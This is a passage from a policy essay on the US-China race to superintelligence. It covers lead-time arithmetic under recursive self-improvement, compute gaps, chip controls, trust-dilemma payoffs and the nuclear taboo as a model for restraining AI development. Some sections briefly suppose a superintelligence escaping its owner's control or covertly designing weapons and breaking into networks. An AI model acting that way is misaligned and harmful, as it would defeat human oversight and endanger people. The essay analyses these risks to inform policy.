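If the normal rate is one doubling a year, the last column corresponds to the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues think an intelligence recursion might achieve.

These figures are only an illustration, because AI capability has no agreed unit and nobody knows the military value of being 32 times as capable. If military strength rose in proportion to AI capability, the leader would be 32 times as strong. But armies also need fuel, factories and trained soldiers, so strength might rise more slowly. If it rose with the fifth root of capability, the leader would be only twice as strong.

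The gap in capability can grow even if the lead in months stays the same. Suppose two countries' AI capabilities double once a year, with one country six months ahead. When each country reaches recursive self-improvement, its rate rises to ten doublings a year. The leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival when it reaches this point, and 6.7 times as capable three months later. After six months, when the rival reaches the same point, the ratio is 32, and it stays there because both now progress at the same rate. If the rival has fewer chips and manages only five doublings a year, the ratio passes 180 after another six months.

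A limit on progress would close the gap again. If the limit came after five doublings, the leader would stop improving just as its rival's recursion began, and the rival would catch up six months later. The leader would have been more than four times as capable as its rival for about seven and a half months. How much that lead matters depends on whether the leader could quickly turn better AI into better weapons or would need years to build them.

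Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the first state to achieve a recursion could outpace its rivals even without an explosion in capability, and might keep its lead for years or indefinitely. The result could be a strategic monopoly. They also describe a lesser advantage, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could wreck a rival's infrastructure or defeat its conventional forces but could not stop its nuclear missiles.

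### How far behind is China?

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. A seven-month lead would make American models 1.5 times as capable as Chinese ones if capability doubled once a year, and 57 times as capable if it doubled ten times a year.

More recent estimates are similar. Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026). Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that tighter American restrictions could result in a lead of up to nine months.

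Some results make the race look closer. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But Moonshot published those results itself, and a company can choose tests that suit its model.

A one-month lag may also represent a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI found that, from January 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and eight index points behind the best closed ones. Reasoning models had previously been gaining about 14 points a year on the same index, so eight points would have taken about seven months. The comparison is rough, and not all open-weight models are Chinese, but it shows how a lag measured in months can shrink while the gap in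 capability does not.

The difference in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This is about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used satellite photographs of the cooling equipment at Horinger, which is in Inner Mongolia, to estimate how much power its computers could use, and Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips it contained.

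The estimate's 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, but Colossus 2 may also have grown by then.

One site is also a poor measure of a whole country's computing power. Wang estimates that the United States has seven times as much as China, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews, a Russian trade site citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October 2026 that foreign cloud services would give them the equivalent of a million H100s that year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. The American rule restricting such rentals came a month after the report, so the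 2027 figure may prove much too high.

### What copying can close

A follower has several advantages over a leader. It knows which methods work, it can hire people who have used them, and it can train its models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's weights. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage writes that the leading companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their models. He therefore expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default.

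How well copying keeps rivals balanced depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubles once a year, a follower must copy each advance within a year to keep the leader from becoming twice as capable as it is. If capability doubles ten times a year, the follower has about five weeks. Recursive self-improvement would also give the leader more reason to keep its best models secret, because selling access to them would let rivals train on their answers.

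Better security has drawbacks for the leader. Katzke and Futerman point out that isolated computers and constant surveillance might drive away talented researchers. Strict security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, making it easier to disable in a single attack.

A country that obtains a perfect copy of a rival's model still needs chips to run it. Two countries with the same model and a sevenfold difference in computing power could run very different numbers of copies. If seven times as many copies were as useful as a model seven times as capable, the difference would equal a lead of 2.8 years if capability doubled once a year, or a little over three months if it doubled ten times a year. This probably overstates the value of extra copies, because a thousand mediocre engineers may not be able to do what one excellent engineer can. Even so, chips seem to be a larger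 part of the American advantage today than a head start of a few months.

Parrack reaches the same conclusion and adds that computing power will increasingly translate into faster AI progress. A company with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so a country with more chips may progress faster once AI does most of the research. In that case, a follower could steal the leader's best model on the first day of a recursion and still fall behind.

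### What chip controls widen

*AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Chinese companies kept up by using smuggled and rented Nvidia chips and the outputs of American models, and that the American government and AI companies moved to block all three at once in November 2026. That leaves China more dependent on chips it can make itself.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's main supplier of AI chips, will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. AI chips need special fast memory, which China has trouble making. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly three-fold to nine-fold over the same period. Together, these changes would only about halve Huawei's disadvantage.

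*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's plentiful electricity could help it narrow the gap. Cheap power lets a company run less efficient chips, but the company still needs enough of them.

Washington could also choose to narrow the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Council gives this as a reason to keep the export controls, but it also shows that the American government has a good deal of control over how unequal the two countries are. Keeping China far behind makes a Chinese bid for superintelligence less likely to succeed, but it also gives China more reason to fear an American one.

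### Gradual progress and slow adoption

Mazarr doubts that any leader would pull away like this, because he expects progress to be gradual and uneven. In biology and strategic decision-making, for example, outcomes depend on so many interacting causes and so much chance that even a very intelligent system could not turn its intelligence directly into results. He also expects superintelligence to require new training methods, which would give rivals more than one route to it.

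This is a good reason to doubt that a 32-fold lead in AI research would mean a 32-fold lead in war. It is a weaker reason to expect leads to stay small. Progress can be both uneven and fast, and a state far ahead only in cyber operations might still be very dangerous.

Others think the frontier matters less than how widely a country uses AI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) calls the competition a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to reach AGI first. Chinese developers seem to take a similar view. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them as competing on measures other than having the most advanced model, partly because they lack chips and partly because of government policy. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts consider applying AI as important as the capability of the best models.

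Katzke and Futerman accept this argument if progress is gradual. Drawing on research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe that compares AI with electricity, they conclude that a country would not need the newest technology to stay militarily competitive. Other states would have time to develop and spread their own.

But diffusion can offset only a limited gap in capability. Suppose a country's benefit from AI is the capability of its models multiplied by the share of its organizations that use them. If the leader's models are 1.4 times as capable as the follower's and a quarter of the leader's organizations use them, the follower draws level when about 35% of its own organizations use AI. If the leader's models are 32 times as capable, the leader gets eight times the benefit even if every organization in the follower's country uses AI. The case for diffusion is therefore convincing at today's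 pace of AI progress, but much weaker in a recursion.

### Would faster progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues for reaching AGI sooner to shorten the ambiguous period before it. She builds on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which states assume the worst when they cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive. She compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

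In her account, AGI could help end this uncertainty. Governments could use it to simulate how an opponent would react to sanctions or a blockade. If rivals ran similar simulations and got similar answers, they would be less likely to misread each other. She assumes that governments and companies could see at least some signs of one another's progress, such as test results and computing power in use.

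In the lead-time model, faster progress shortens the ambiguous period, but it also gives governments far more to fear from the same error in intelligence. Suppose a government knows that its rival is six months ahead, give or take three months. If capability doubles once a year, the rival is between 1.2 and 1.7 times as capable. If capability doubles ten times a year, the rival is between 6 and 181 times as capable.

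Clear information can also frighten the side that is behind. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. American officials then publicised American superiority. This reassured Americans, but historians count the exposure of Soviet weakness among the reasons Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

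Kreps is right that uncertainty makes crises more dangerous, and better information would probably help two countries that were nearly equal. But she admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress and its rival does not. Recursive self-improvement would make that disadvantage larger. She also placed full AGI 15 to 30 years away, and a plan to shorten that wait is less useful if AGI is already close.

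### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman examine the usual argument for an American race to superintelligence by accepting its assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They say an American project would then face a dilemma. Either spies can steal its results and China keeps pace, or they cannot and China may attack the project to avoid defeat.

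A winner would face two more dangers. An AI strong enough to defeat every army would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control, and a government racing its rivals would have little time to prevent this. If the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would hold enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this, and its loss would remove the main reason for wanting the United States to win.

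They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. If it were 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman set the payoff low because they take all three dangers seriously. A president who expects to control the AI, keep the peace and respect the constitution would set it higher.

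The dilemma over espionage also leaves out a middle case, in which China steals or copies enough to stay several months behind. China would not be desperate in that position, which is close to its situation since 2023. A recursion would make the middle case hard to sustain, because a lag of several months would no longer be small.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share most of this analysis and add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States would be taking on these dangers to win a race that it might be starting itself. They also suggest that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to go to war over it, but also less likely to prepare for losing control of it.

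### Would equality last?

Near-equality in AI capability would remove one cause of war, because neither side would expect the other to dominate it. In an IAPS article, Oscar Delaney thinks China is unlikely to lose its independence if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. But nearly equal rivals may also race harder, since either could win. Katzke and Futerman consider the case in which China doesn't attack because it expects a good chance of winning the race, which would have to be so close that neither side could spare anything for safety.

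A large lead gives the leader time to be careful. If rivals ignored a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, a company with a seven-month lead could observe it and still be ahead, but a company with a one-month lead would lose its lead. Equal capability therefore makes it harder for one country to slow down alone and more important for both to slow down together.

Each would then have to worry about a breakout, in which the other secretly speeds up. Suppose both have agreed to a pace of one doubling a year, and one of them cheats. The table shows how much more capable the cheat is when its rival finds out:

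| The cheat's secret pace | Found out after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two doublings a year | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Ten doublings a year | 1.7 | 4.8 | 23 |

A month of secret recursion would add nearly 70% to a country's AI capability, whereas hiding 50 warheads under New START would have added only 3% to its arsenal. If the rival then started its own recursion at the same speed, it would stop the gap from growing but not close it.

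A small breakout might still not be worth the risk. An AI lead of 1.7 to 1 would probably not allow a government to defeat a nuclear-armed rival, so it would have to keep cheating for months without being caught. Its chance of doing so depends more on inspectors and spies than on how equal the two sides were at the start. But uncertainty about the balance could make a government bolder. Rendall and colleagues warn that because AI is so hard to count, two countries could go to war, each believing it would probably win.

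Even with equally capable models, the United States and China would not be equally safe, because America has more chips. Suppose that during recursive self-improvement America could double its models' capability ten times a year and China five times. If China cheated for three months, it would be twice as capable as America by the time America found out, and America could catch up in less than three more months. If America cheated for three months, it would be nearly five times as capable as China, and China would fall further behind even at full speed. Beijing would therefore have good reason to demand limits on computing power as well as on models, much as Senator Jackson demanded equal numbers of launchers. Agreeing would require Washington to give up its advantage in chips, which is the part of its lead that is hardest to copy.

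## Could a norm like the nuclear taboo cover superintelligence?

Inspectors and spies will miss some cheating, so a limit on AI would be safer if governments felt breaking it was wrong as well as risky. Many people now feel that way about using nuclear weapons, but few did in 1945.

### How non-use became a prohibition

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation helps explain why the United States and the Soviet Union spared each other, but not why nuclear powers spared enemies that could not retaliate. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons.

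In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) attributes part of this restraint to a taboo, which she defines as the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, not merely a habit of not using them. She looked for signs of this belief in the records of four American wars. If only practical concerns had mattered, officials would have talked about targets, costs and escalation, and never about right and wrong.

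Nina Tannenwald found that no nuclear taboo existed in 1945. Conventional raids had already burned Japanese cities, and most officials saw the atomic bomb as an extension of that bombing. After the war, 80% of Americans surveyed approved of using it.

Five years later, during the Korean War, American officials hesitated to use atomic weapons. One at the State Department warned that an atomic attack would turn world opinion against the United States even if conventional bombs could have done the same damage. Truman later recalled resisting generals who wanted to bomb Chinese cities: "I could not bring myself to order the slaughter of 25,000,000." The Joint Chiefs of Staff also objected on practical grounds, including the small stockpile and the lack of good targets.

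President Eisenhower had fewer scruples about atomic weapons. His National Security Council discussed them seven times in the spring of 1953, and he complained about "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". In May the council approved a plan to attack China with them if peace talks failed. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later, so we don't know whether the taboo would have stopped Eisenhower.

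By the 1960s many officials would not discuss using nuclear weapons. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, described some hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. They opposed all of them, including one whose nuclear explosion would have only conventional effects on the target and another whose explosion would take place inside the United States.

Richard Nixon probably did not share the nuclear taboo, but Tannenwald argues that it constrained him because other people did. In 1969 Nixon's aides planned a massive attack on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on supply routes, and he cancelled it after huge protests. This is weak evidence of a specifically nuclear taboo, because the protesters opposed the whole war. The 1991 Gulf War is better evidence, because President George H. W. Bush decided beforehand not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq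 used chemical ones.

The nuclear taboo came largely from people outside the governments that had the bomb. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) credits a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons, and finds that the American government resisted them for decades. The Soviet Union helped for its own reasons, backing the Stockholm Appeal, a petition to ban atomic weapons, in 1950, when its own arsenal was tiny. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and more than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb.

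### Prudence or taboo?

The political scientist T. V. Paul thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), he points out that nuclear powers still plan for nuclear war, and people do not usually make plans to break a taboo. He calls non-use a tradition, which leaders have kept up mainly out of prudence, because using the bomb would ruin their country's reputation and encourage others to use it.

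The non-use of nuclear weapons may also need less explanation than either account assumes. The political scientist John Mueller argues that developed countries were turning against major war anyway. In her 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald replies that nuclear powers still fought many smaller wars, and that deterrence explains non-use least well in those cases.

The difference between prudence and taboo matters most when breaking the rule would bring a large advantage. A leader who follows the rule only out of prudence then has a reason to break it, but a taboo should still restrain at least some leaders. Researchers have tested this on the public with survey experiments, in which groups of people read slightly different versions of the same story.

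Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans whether they would prefer a nuclear or a conventional strike on a hypothetical terrorist laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. Both strikes would kill the same number of civilians. About 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90% chance of success, and about 51% did when the conventional strike had only a 45% chance. Those who opposed using nuclear weapons seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other countries might follow.

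A later experiment gave respondents a choice like Truman's. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a hypothetical scenario in which Iran had attacked an American warship and Congress had declared war (Stanford News, 2017). The president could send troops to march on Tehran or use a nuclear weapon to shock Iran into surrendering. The invasion would kill 20,000 Americans, and the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. About 60% approved of the nuclear strike, according to The Harvard Crimson's (2017) report on a talk by Sagan. In a version with two million civilian deaths, approval was still almost 60%. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, conclude that Americans have not developed a moral taboo against using nuclear weapons or killing civilians.

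Other countries may be similar. Experiments in the United States and India, described in the national security publication Lawfare, found 37% to 54% support for nuclear use against targets without nuclear weapons. Support was no lower when an ally carried out the attack.

These results weaken the case for a public taboo, but they do not refute Tannenwald, whose evidence is mostly about leaders. Respondents also knew how many people each option would kill, whereas generals in Korea couldn't agree on whether there was anything worth bombing. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from a Stanford research centre, adds that people's views shift with the arguments they meet in the press. Still, Nixon held back partly because he expected public outrage, and a future president who had read these surveys might expect less.

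### What helped the taboo to form

Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do, but the 80% approval of the bombing afterwards shows that a catastrophe does not create a taboo by itself. Campaigners had to persuade people that the bomb was different from other weapons. Campaigners against superintelligence have had no comparable disaster to point to. A small disaster might help them, but the one they fear most could leave nobody able to learn from it.

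The nuclear taboo also benefited from a clear line. The smallest nuclear weapons are not much more powerful than the largest conventional bombs, and in the 1950s Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected them to become conventional weapons eventually. By the time Cohen gave his talk, officials had settled on a simpler rule that forbade any nuclear explosion in war. People had to choose that rule, but physics made it easy to apply. AI research has no such natural boundary, because AI takes over the work gradually.

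The nuclear taboo grew stronger with each crisis that ended without a nuclear strike, because a later strike became harder to justify. By 1991 the tradition of non-use was more than 45 years old. A norm against superintelligence may have only a few years to take hold. The nuclear taboo might survive one violation if the results horrified people, but a norm against superintelligence might not, because the first superintelligence could make its owner too powerful for any norm to constrain, or escape its owner's control.

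Finally, nuclear powers usually had little to lose by abstaining. The United States could defeat Iraq in 1991 without the bomb. A state that gives up superintelligence may think it is giving up the future, especially if its rival does not stop. The earlier model of a state deciding whether to race gives some idea of how much a norm could do. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing the project to sabotage costs 10 and halting costs 2. Racing then pays if the chance of finishing is above 7%. If breaking the norm also costs the state 15 in lost allies and support at home, the threshold rises to

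(10 − 2 + 15) / (100 + 10) ≈ 21%

So the norm would stop a state that was unsure of success, but not one that thought it had an even chance.

Tannenwald would object to treating the loss from abstaining as fixed. In her view, the United States had good conventional options in 1991 partly because the stigma on nuclear weapons had encouraged it to develop them. A norm against superintelligence could likewise push companies towards narrower systems for medicine or engineering, which would make abstaining easier later. This is a good argument for establishing the norm early, though narrow systems would do little to reassure a government that expected its rival to cheat.

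### Using a weapon and building one

The nuclear taboo forbids using nuclear weapons but not possessing them. The world's arsenals grew to nearly 70,000 weapons in the 1980s, long after leaders had begun to speak of a taboo. Nuclear powers could accept the taboo partly because each kept its weapons and could retaliate if somebody else broke the rule.

A norm against bids for superintelligence would have to forbid building it. A promise to build a superintelligence but never use it for domination would not reassure anybody who feared losing control, since an AI could escape without anyone deciding to use it. The promise would not do much to reassure a rival government either, because the whole world would see a nuclear strike, but a superintelligence could spend months designing weapons or breaking into networks before outsiders noticed. A state that obeyed a norm against building superintelligence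 would also have none of its own if its rival cheated.

A norm against building superintelligence would have one advantage over the nuclear taboo, which forbids use. A president can order a nuclear strike in minutes with the help of a few officers, whereas a large AI project needs many people for a long time, and any of them might object. Suppose 1,000 people know about a secret project, and each independently has a one-in-2,000 chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 39%. If a strong norm raises each person's chance to one in 200, the chance of exposure rises to 99%. But automation would weaken this safeguard. If AI did most of the research and only 50 people knew about the project, the chance of exposure would be 22% even with the strong norm.

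Some existing norms forbid making or developing something, and are therefore closer models than the nuclear taboo:

| Norm | What it forbids | What countries lose by obeying | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-proliferation | Acquiring nuclear weapons, for all but five countries | A deterrent of their own | Nine countries have the bomb |
| Halt in nuclear testing | Nuclear test explosions | Little, if they have already tested a lot | Only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested between 1997 and 2025 |
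| Ban on human reproductive cloning | Creating a child who is a genetic copy of someone else | Almost nothing | No confirmed births |

Non-proliferation is the most encouraging precedent in one respect, because it shows that countries can stop expecting to build a powerful weapon. Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once assumed that they would acquire the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty required most countries to go without nuclear weapons while five kept theirs, and it came with inspections and help with nuclear energy. An AI treaty that let the leading countries continue would exempt the United States and China, the two countries it most needed to restrain.

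The halt in nuclear testing did restrain the leading nuclear powers. Countries had carried out more than 2,000 tests by 1996, when a treaty banning all of them opened for signature. It has never entered into force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, but most nuclear powers stopped testing anyway. The United States had data from more than 1,000 tests and could simulate further ones, so a halt helped to preserve its lead. Seismometers also made it hard to test in secret. Even this norm is not secure. In October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing again, although his energy secretary then said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

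Human cloning shows that a norm against making something can form without a disaster. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within a year, 19 European countries had signed an agreement against cloning people. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005, but the vote was split, with 84 in favor, 34 against and 37 abstentions, because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. However, cloning people offered governments no military advantage, and an early attempt would probably have harmed the child. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a related norm in 2018 by editing the genes of twin girls, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison. With superintelligence, the government responsible for punishing a violation might be funding the project itself.

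### Three calls for restraint

The clearest attempt to start a norm against building superintelligence is a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published on October 22, 2025. It calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signers on the first day. The total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

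The signers were unusually varied, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The prohibition may have drawn such broad support partly because it is conditional. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. A condition makes a statement easier to sign, but it also makes the statement less likely to lead to a taboo, because governments that want to go ahead can argue that enough scientists already agree that it is safe.

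The institute released a poll of Americans along with the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% favoured the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because people can dislike unregulated development and still want their country to build it first.

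A more serious weakness is that the poll didn't ask people to weigh a prohibition on superintelligence against the risk of a rival building it first. Sagan and Valentino designed their Iran experiment to fix a similar gap in earlier polls, which had never asked Americans to choose between killing foreign civilians and losing large numbers of their own soldiers. Support for a prohibition might fall if respondents were told that China was a year from building superintelligence. An experiment could test this by varying the rival's progress, as Press and colleagues varied the conventional strike's chance of success. That would be more informative than another poll about superintelligence in general.

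On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies made a more cautious request in a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to back international work on ways, including technology and rules, to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Fortune (2026) names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta among the signers. The programmer Simon Willison later put the number of signers at 1,324.

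The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter want governments to be able to slow AI development later. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* stresses that they are not calling for a slowdown now. They want the option because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also identifies as the main obstacle. The letter is weak evidence of a norm, because its signers carried on building. But it is unusual for so many people inside an industry to ask for the means to restrain it, and they are also the people who would have to report a secret project.

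On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He wants nations to adopt the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain plans to seek an international agreement on human oversight when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

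Burnham's principle would allow governments to build superintelligence as long as they didn't lose control of it. OpenAI's proposal of the same day for limits on AI capability also allowed the limits to rise. A government confident in its engineers could accept either and keep racing. Human control also wouldn't reassure a rival that feared domination, because its enemies would be the ones in control. But because the principle lets governments keep building, it may attract more of them than a prohibition would, and a widely accepted norm could be a base for a stricter one. The nuclear taboo also grew alongside narrower agreements, such as treaties that kept nuclear weapons out of Latin America.

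### Do norms follow strategy?

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms about building superintelligence to adapt as national security officials come to understand the danger. States would then have little difficulty justifying sabotage at home and abroad.

The history of the nuclear taboo shows that norms can change quickly. American officials were already worrying about the bomb's reputation five years after Hiroshima. But strategists expected a different change. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons once more countries had them. According to Tannenwald, the taboo began to emerge before the superpowers reached a strategic stalemate, and against the wishes of the strongest nuclear power. If she is right, officials who understand the strategic facts may have less influence over such a norm than protesters and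 weaker states.

People might also come to believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world. They might then treat their own country's project as a patriotic duty and an attack on it as an outrage. Countries with no chance of building it first have the best reason to promote a norm against building it, as non-nuclear states did with nuclear weapons in the 1950s. But they probably wouldn't support sabotage, because most of them depend on the data centres that would be attacked.

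### The norm that protects data centres

For now, the norm against attacking a data centre is stronger than any norm against building one. Most governments would see bombing a commercial data centre in peacetime as aggression, but they see building one as ordinary business. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations that states should not use cyber operations to damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Britain added data centres to its list of critical infrastructure in 2024. States often break the 2015 rule secretly, but they rarely defend doing so in public.

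Rivals have made even stronger promises about nuclear sites. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. The agreement covers enrichment plants as well as power stations, so it protects places where each country can make material for bombs. It is a working precedent for Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China promise not to interfere with each other's AI. MAIM takes the opposite approach, relying on the threat of sabotage against a rival's AI projects.

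A norm against building superintelligence could coexist with a norm against attacking data centres if the protection were conditional. The laws of war treat hospitals this way. A hospital loses its protection if soldiers use it to harm the enemy, but the enemy must first give a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply. Under a similar rule for AI, states could not attack an ordinary data centre, but one that ran a forbidden recursion would lose its protection if the owner ignored a warning.

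Reactions to attacks on nuclear facilities suggest that governments already think somewhat like this. In 1981 the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under inspection. Few leaders condemned the 2007 bombing of a reactor that Syria had hidden from inspectors. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before Israel began bombing. The G7 leaders then affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, although China and many other countries condemned the attack. Power and alliances influenced all of these reactions, but countries that broke the norm against building do seem to have lost some sympathy as a result.

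A conditional rule needs good evidence about what is happening inside a data centre. Suppose one large data centre in 100 is running a forbidden project. If spies would identify it 90% of the time but would also wrongly accuse 5% of the innocent ones, an accused data centre has only about a 15% chance of being guilty. If inspections cut false accusations to one in 1,000 innocent data centres, that chance rises to about 90%. Until evidence of that quality exists, other governments that see the damage to a data centre will have to rely on the attacker's account of what its owner was doing.
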